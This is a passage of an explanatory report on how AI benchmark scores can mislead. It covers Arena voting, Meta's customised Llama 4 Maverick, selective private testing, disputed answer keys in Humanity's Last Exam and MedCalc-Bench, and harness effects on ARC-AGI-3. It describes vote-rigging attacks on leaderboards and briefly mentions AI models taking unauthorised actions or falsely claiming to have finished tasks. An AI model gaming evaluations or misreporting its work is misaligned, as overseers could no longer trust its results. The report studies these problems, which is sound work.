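A vote is accurate if a real person read both answers and clicked on the one they liked better. Votes from bots are wrong observations, and so are votes from people who recognised a model and wanted it to win. A visitor who prefers a false answer has still cast a correct vote, because Arena collects only preferences.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the visitor had preferred an answer about *The Wizard of Oz* that attributed a made-up quotation to Dorothy. Surge would have disagreed with about half of the votes if visitors had voted at random, so taken at face value, 52% means that the votes carried almost no information about quality as Surge judges it. But even careful judges would often disagree when two answers are close in quality, and specialists often disagree with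 one another. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid visitors judge badly. Its Dorothy example is easy to check against the film, though, and it shows that a visitor can honestly prefer an answer that contains a mistake.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). That version, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download.

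LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles (its word for one comparison of two answers), with the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that LMArena was updating its policies. It then added the downloadable version to the public vote. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked 32nd by 12 April. The experimental version fell to fifth under "style control", which adjusts the ratings for the length and formatting of answers.

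Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that the one on LMArena was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that readers had no notice that the score did not apply to the free model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. He said users saw uneven quality because outside services were still setting up the model.

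Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, conceded in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times that Meta had "fudged" the Llama 4 results slightly by running different versions on different tests to raise the scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, who had denied training on test sets. LeCun did not run the generative AI group and was leaving to start his own company, but his account fits what Meta's own announcement said about the chat version.

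The votes were sound, but readers assumed they applied to a different model. LMArena could correct the ranking within about a week because Meta had published the standard version. If a model is closed, outsiders have no copy to inspect and would struggle to tell whether the company sells the version that visitors voted on.

### The best of 27

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader criticism, combining records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They sampled battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google this way, plus another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for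 image tasks. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS conference version attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider".

A provider could see the scores of all its private variants and release only the one it liked best, leaving the other scores unpublished. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of one model. Each copy's score is the model's true level plus a chance error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true level. The company can therefore expect to publish an inflated score without having improved the model.

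Near a 50% win rate, the share of wins in *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and each rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. The standard error of a rating is therefore roughly 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Identical copies | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | In points after 1,000 votes | In points after 3,000 votes |
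|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested the smallest case on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since 17 points is only about one standard error of the difference. But a company can exploit this noise by keeping the higher score, which in this case would gain it four places.

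The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues first put the gain from private testing at about 100 points. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that they had merely drawn numbers from bell curves whose width they had chosen. The revised paper simulates battles and estimates a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one summary line still gives the old figure. Arena's simulation, with 50 identical submissions and 3,000 votes, found a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table.

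Most of the remaining gap arises because the two sides simulated different things. Arena used identical copies, so its 11 points are all luck, whereas Singh and colleagues used variants that differ in quality. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 6.3, the top scorer should appear about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a real preference among Arena's visitors, and the other 4 are luck.

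Arena argues that fresh votes after release remove the lucky part. This is sound as long as people cast those votes. If Arena pooled 3,000 lucky votes with 3,000 new ones, the 13-point error would shrink to about 6. Arena also regards the real part as a benefit, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This argument is weaker, because a rival that submits only one variant can expect an average result from its own range, and readers can't see how many variants each company submitted. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first public reply skipped this point and said only that it publishes the released model's score.

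Whether the practice was secret depends partly on wording. Arena pointed to a public policy from March 2024, in which LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. Arena added that any provider could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants, which the old policy evidently had not done.

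### Unequal sampling and removed models

Private variants also bring in more data, since each one receives prompts from visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data on the site and Google 19.2%. A single model from either company took part in up to 34% of battles on some days, while no model from Reka, a small startup, exceeded 3.3% on any day. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

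Arena also objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The current version of the paper gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't publish everything needed to rebuild them. Together that is 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the share.

Prompts from Arena are useful to developers because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Its MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead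 of human votes, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues answer this in part by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's own rankings.

Singh and colleagues' finding about removed models is more directly relevant to the ratings. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but they found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones, a modest imbalance.

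Removing a model can change the ratings of the models that stay. In one simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is removed before visitors turn to the second kind, B's rating includes its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed. Removing D halfway through changed the simulated ranking of the four models. If removals split the models into two groups with no battles between them, the votes could not determine how far apart the groups are.

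Arena now says it reweights votes to keep ratings unbiased no matter how often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for a model that appears rarely, but a retired model gets no new votes to reweight.

### Planted votes

Arena hides the models' names to keep voters impartial, but an attacker who can recognise a model's answers can vote for it whenever it appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, tested this on an offline copy of the site. Without bot protection, roughly a thousand votes were enough to promote a chosen model or demote a competitor.

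*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found a more efficient method, also working offline, with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Bradley–Terry ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rank. An attacker can therefore use every battle instead of waiting for the target, which would appear in only one battle in 65 if the site picked pairs evenly. This can raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

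A few hundred votes can shift a new model's score, because new models have far fewer than 1.7 million votes of their own. Suppose a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equal opponents, and an attacker adds 100 votes in its favour. Its win rate rises to 600 out of 1,100, or 54.5%, which raises its score by about 32 points. A company could expect to gain less than that by luck from testing 50 copies privately.

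The researchers behind the first attack worked with Arena's developers on defences, and the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a service that tries to tell people from bots. Singh and colleagues also list limits on votes per internet address and software that looks for malicious users. The vote-rigging paper reports tests of several defences and concludes that stronger ones were needed.

Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases data, so outsiders cannot see how many it caught or whether it discarded honest ones. Singh and colleagues say this is why they could not investigate manipulation themselves.

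### Who can recompute the ranking

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, claims that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Arena has published the code that computes the ratings, but only "a fraction" of the data. An outsider can run the code on that fraction and check that it works as described. Recomputing the ranking on the website would require all the votes behind it, including those that Arena discarded, and only Arena has the full set. The public files that Singh and colleagues used in 2025 held about 2 million votes, but only about 100,000 came with the conversations, which are needed to judge whether a vote was reasonable.

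The companies on the leaderboard see more of the data than the public does. A provider that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model, and Arena gives providers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. An earlier version of Arena's policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, also let providers get up to 20% of the votes from such a test.

The rules have improved since the Maverick case. A provider that wants a score at launch for a model not yet generally released must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. Arena treats scores from private testing as preliminary until it has enough new votes from after the release. Since June 2025, a public list has also recorded every model retired from battles. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven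 LLM Evaluation* (2026), let providers choose a public model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the visitor's question), which could have given them another way to tune its style for voters. The current version no longer mentions this option.

Arena has not accepted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish the score of every variant tested. Providers may still test several variants, withdraw any of them and release the one they prefer. Arena could publish the number of variants tested for each listed model without revealing anything else about the unreleased ones, and readers could estimate the advantage from a table like the one above.

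Arena earns money from companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with, and said its revenue comes from paid evaluations for AI labs and other businesses. Its investors are mostly venture capital firms, along with the University of California's investment office. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports a third round in October 2026, by which time annualised revenue had grown from $30 million to $100 million. None of the critics has shown that a payment changed a rating, but no outsider appears to have audited the full vote record, which would require Arena's help.

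When it announced the latest round, Arena said the world needs "a neutral third party" to measure how safe AI is in real use, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, which gives the statement in Spanish. Arena has added a preliminary ranking for alignment, which covers faults such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI models lead the ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. Preference is a poor guide to such faults, because whether a model finished a task is a matter of fact, and a visitor who sees only a confident final message may not be able to tell.

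## Expert labels that other experts dispute

Arena's visitors only have to say which answer they prefer, but a chemistry or medicine test needs someone, usually a specialist, who knows which answer is correct. That person's verdict becomes the label a grader uses to mark the models' answers. Few people can check such a label, and those who can often disagree with it or with one another.

### An exam made of questions that models failed

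The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes. Several leading models tried each question first, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions to human reviewers.

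This filter concentrates wrong answer keys. About three-quarters of the questions ask for an exact answer, so, as with FrontierMath, a model will almost never match a wrong key. If 5% of 70,000 submissions had a wrong key, nearly all 3,500 would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that got through. This estimate is rough, since contributors could revise a question and try again, but it shows how much the human reviewers had to catch. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

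In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reviewed the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with its own agent, Crow, and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's figure for the contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points.

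One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key lists one hour, citing a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an outside expert think the standard allows an hour only for vials and requires pharmacists to use ampoules immediately.

The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. Most of the gap between this and FutureHouse's 29% comes from how each side counted. The organisers said their figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. The remaining four percentage points are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two reviews also covered somewhat different questions.

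The number of experts who must disagree before a label counts as wrong can matter far more than this. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, five physicians answered each of 100 clinical questions. At least three physicians contradicted the answer key on 20 questions, but at least four did so on only 3 questions. Requiring several experts to disagree misses errors that only one specialist would notice, but accepting a single specialist's objection means counting that specialist's own mistakes as errors in the test.

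### Revising the whole exam

FutureHouse released the questions that passed its review as a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models made eight attempts at each question to show where their answers differed from the answer key. In-house experts then decided whether to keep each question. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

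They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The last two columns of the table cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
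| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues do not give the number of changed questions alongside these scores, but their share of the exam can be estimated from the table. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Most of the other models' scores lead to nearly the same figure. This is close to FutureHouse's 29% for chemistry and biology, even with the uncertain questions still unresolved.

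Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Their revision does not appear to have favoured Qwen, since four of its six rivals gained more than it did and no model overtook another.

### Audit-then-score

The HLE revision was a single large project, but researchers at Amazon and two universities propose making revision part of every test run. They studied "deep research" reports, which are long surveys that an AI system writes after searching the web. One sentence in such a report may combine findings from several papers, so checking it can take hours.

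In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students who had published in the field they were checking. Each student labelled sentences from AI-written reports as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. Some of the sentences were hidden tests whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Most of these tests were real sentences that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing cause and effect or extending a finding to cases it did not cover. The researchers only had to confirm that their change made the sentence false, which is much easier than checking a sentence from scratch. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

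They labelled 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly (60.8%). Huang and colleagues then used a procedure called audit-then-score, in which an AI agent, the challenger, labels the same sentences. Where it disagrees with the current label, it has to submit its evidence and reasoning. An auditor, here the student, compares this submission with the case for the existing label and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger. The challenger receives its score for that version of the test only after this audit.

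Accuracy on the hidden sentences rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% over three rounds with successively stronger challengers. The breakdown published for the first audit shows where the improvement came from, and the counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Student's first label | Challenger's label | Sentences | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
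| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The challenger helped students correct their labels on 32 sentences and misled them on four. After the audit, the students had labelled 115 of the 143 sentences correctly, compared with 104 for the challenger.

In Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Huang and colleagues conclude that the students who served as experts became far more reliable as auditors than they had been when labelling alone. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because 120 of the 143 hidden sentences contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. The students beat that figure only in the last two rounds, and some of their improvement may have come from growing more suspicious. Huang and colleagues also report no comparison group of students who rechecked their labels without an AI agent, so it is hard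 to tell how much the agent's evidence helped beyond simply taking a second look.

The project took more than 400 hours of expert time, and auditing took less of it than the original labelling. On the test set, the first round of labelling took about two-thirds of the time, and the number of sentences that needed work fell from 621 to 182 by the last audit.

### MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as one for the risk of stroke. AI models helped create the labels. GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the patient's details, and ordinary programs did the arithmetic.

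Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-examined all 1,047 test questions. They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check each label five times against the notes and the record of how the label was made, and flagged a label only if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. They flagged 279 labels, or 26.6% of the test. In one faulty calculation, the program for a coma scale had counted the same value twice.

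Next, the same model recalculated every score without seeing the old label, again in five runs. The runs agreed closely enough to produce a new label for 887 questions. The new label differed from the old one by more than 5% on 220 of these, and the model marked another 66 scores as impossible to calculate from the notes. Together these 286 questions are 27.3% of the test. This is close to the audit's 26.6%, but the agreement is weak evidence because one model produced both figures.

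Three physicians from the research team then reviewed 50 of the questions with the largest disagreements, with one physician per question. They worked out most of the scores from scratch without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with 37 of the new labels (74%) and 10 of the old ones (20%). If a fifth of all 286 disputed old labels were also right, the share of wrong labels in the test would fall from 27% to about 22%. This adjustment is rough because Ye and colleagues had chosen the most extreme disagreements.

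Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions when graded with the old labels. Ye and colleagues estimate that the old labels understate the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. But physicians had checked only a small part of the new labels, so some of that difference may reflect other models agreeing with Gemini.

A training experiment provides more independent evidence. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the benchmark's separate training questions, one with the old labels and one with the new. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% late in training, compared with 38.4% for the copy trained on the old labels, so the new training labels are probably closer to what physicians would say.

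### What agreement between experts shows

Test makers often cite agreement between experts as evidence that their labels are sound. As with AI models, some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the error consistency between models, but uses the raters' own verdicts:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rate of yes and no but judged independently. In an invented example, two chemists review 100 answer keys.

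| | B: key is right | B: key is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: key is right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: key is wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The chemists agree on 90 of the 100 keys, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance they would both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If they had both approved 45 keys and both rejected 45, they would still have agreed on 90, but pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

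Kappa can look poor just because faults are rare. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, experts checked exam questions for technical flaws. They agreed on most questions, but a related version of kappa was low or negative for several rare kinds of flaw. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* reports on a more balanced task, in which two experts agreed on the sentiment of 59% of 210 posts, with a kappa of 0.34.

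The kappa formula doesn't take the correct answer into account, so if both chemists learned the same false fact from the same textbook, they could approve the same wrong keys and still reach a kappa of 1. In the first DeepFact audit, the student and the challenger were both right on 64 hidden sentences and both wrong on 16, so one in five of their shared verdicts was false. In pilot work by Huang and colleagues, second reviewers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

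### Do revised labels drift towards AI answers?

The circularity objection to the MMLU audits also applies to audit-then-score, because a label can change only when an AI agent objects to it. After enough rounds, a high score could mainly reflect how similar a model is to the models that revised the test.

One of the HLE revisions shows how this could happen. In speculative decoding, one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft when the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips run the two steps differently and the results differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had run the check on real hardware could still defend the original answer, and most models would probably give the new one.

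The HLE scores are harder to interpret. After the revision, all seven models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. Drift would explain this, but so would the original filter. It admitted questions with correct keys only if they were hard, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong, and the models would do well on it once someone fixed the key.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune their test to the habits of its challengers and auditors. They keep dated versions and a log of changes, and they publish the reasoning behind each label so that others can contest it. They plan to let AI agents do most of the auditing and to bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels, or about 47 of the 944. An agent can trigger an audit only if it scores better on the hidden sentences than the current labels do.

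These safeguards should work well against plain errors. They are weaker for contested claims, because the hidden sentences have clear answers, and the test's labels on disputed points could drift without reducing accuracy on those sentences. The results also raise some concern, because two versions of DeepFact-Eval, the fact-checking agent that Huang and colleagues built, helped revise the test as challengers in the last two rounds. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the finished test, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. Its lead may well be real, since the agent that had been the first challenger scored only 68.8%, but a test that DeepFact-Eval had not helped revise would provide better evidence.

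Ye and colleagues handled this risk better on the questions that physicians reviewed. The physicians worked out most of the scores without seeing the AI's answer, so it could not sway them. Random blind checks like the one on CyberGym's labels would also help, because they would cover labels that no AI had disputed.

### Mistakes and questions without one answer

Some disputes are about a plain mistake. Anyone who reads the pharmacy standard carefully can see whether it allows an hour for ampoules and correct the key. Other questions have no single right answer. Another HLE question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it may be neither a gas nor chemically noble, and that published figures for terrestrial matter leave it out. More research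 would not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on what "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter" mean.

Zhai and colleagues found both kinds of problem, in proportions that varied by subject. Among the questions that failed their first check, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide whether most answers were correct. They used the label "uncertain" both for questions that have no answer and for questions that needed a specialist they did not have. For the second group, they recorded what kind of expertise each question needs.

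Giving an ambiguous item a single label also distorts the count of a model's mistakes. In the study of posts about pregnancy and weight, the two experts initially disagreed on 63 of the 150 test posts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from the final label on 46% of those posts and on 26% of the rest. Some of the extra "errors" are probably defensible readings that one of the experts initially shared.

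A test maker can avoid this by allowing other verdicts. DeepFact has an "inconclusive" label, and Ye and colleagues give a model credit for declining to calculate a score when the notes lack the necessary information. HLE has no such option. The full HLE-Verified scores appear to include the 689 uncertain questions, so a model can still lose marks for disagreeing with an answer that Zhai and colleagues could not confirm.

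## One model, different scores on rerunning

A model can score differently the second time someone tests it, even when nobody disputes the answer key. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

The test consists of small puzzle games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes as "novel, abstract, turn-based environments". A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before the test's launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished that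 level.

ARC Prize itself ran Astra both times, on games it doesn't publish. The main difference was the harness, particularly what information the model could retain. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations by summarising them, which OpenAI calls compaction.

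| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

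The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but this hardly matters, because the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

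ARC Prize kept its harness plain because a developer can build knowledge of a particular game into a harness, and the score then reflects the developer's intelligence as well as the model's. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of particular games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

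Each of Astra's scores is therefore a fair record of a different set-up. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a paying customer could get from Astra.

### How OpenAI reported the result

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table there puts this figure beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's harness and two changed settings, but the footnote omits that the other two scores came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scores 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

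TNW's launch coverage repeated the unequal comparison without the caveat, as TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The launch page also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on Astra beating the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize specifies that this happened in the Provider Adapter. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

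### What ARC Prize verifies

ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it has evaluated the model on its hidden test set through its official process. The harness has to send the games to the servers of the company whose model is playing, so ARC Prize calls this set "Semi-Private" and requires the company to agree to retain no data. Its testing policy bans web search and requires any other tool to be declared in the published settings. ARC Prize publishes the benchmarking code and replays of individual games. Three outside professors review the policy, but not each result.

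Verification doesn't establish that a second run would give the same score. Under the policy, ARC Prize uses a single run and doesn't average. For example, Astra's Standard score was 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort, and a reader can't tell whether this unexpected drop would recur on a second run.

The policy also caps each run at $10,000, yet each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000. Together they cost about $358,000, so few outsiders could afford to repeat the runs even if ARC Prize gave them the games. Outsiders can run the published code on the public games, which checks the method but not the official score.

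### Prompts, harnesses and hosts

Most models don't get two official scores on the same day, so readers usually have to compare results from different testers. Epoch AI examined how much the testers' choices matter, starting with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four popular testing programs each word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, and the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

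The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributes this range to the configuration. But Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant and saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same program.

The harness has a clearer effect on agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task coding test, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Different harnesses can give a model different tools, which change what it can do.

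The choice of host can matter even more for open models, which many companies offer on their own servers. Epoch ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

Many of the lost points came from technical errors rather than mistakes in science. Epoch retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. Mancer and AtlasCloud returned some empty or cut-off replies, and Mancer also refused requests that exceeded its rate limit. Fireworks did well when Epoch called it directly, but had both problems when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Epoch normally resolves such errors before it reports a score on its own leaderboard.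 OpenRouter paid for the runs on its platform, but Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

Other faults are harder to notice because the model still answers normally. Epoch sent a reasoning setting through OpenRouter, but it didn't reach Amazon's Bedrock service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

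### Why the same settings can give another score

Even when a tester keeps the prompt, harness and host fixed, a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next because its choice of words is partly random. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the most probable next word, which removes this source of variation but not all the others.

A host processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the host's chips add numbers. The chips round after each addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The real differences are far smaller, but when two words are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may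 then differ too. Epoch also found a small, measurable effect from how a host divides a model among several chips.

The model or its software may also have changed between the two runs, even if the name stayed the same. Hosts often serve new models with bugs that they fix later. If a rerun gives a different score, the first score may still have been right for the system originally tested. Once a company withdraws a version, outsiders usually can't rerun it unless they have a copy.

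Testers also change how they run a test. ARC Prize adopted a new default prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, and this prompt explicitly invited models to carry information forward. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced that it would not retest the six earlier models because this would cost an estimated $40,000. Their scores may be too low by comparison, since memory turned out to matter so much on this test.

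### How large a gap chance explains

For a model that passes 80% of a 500-item test, the standard error is

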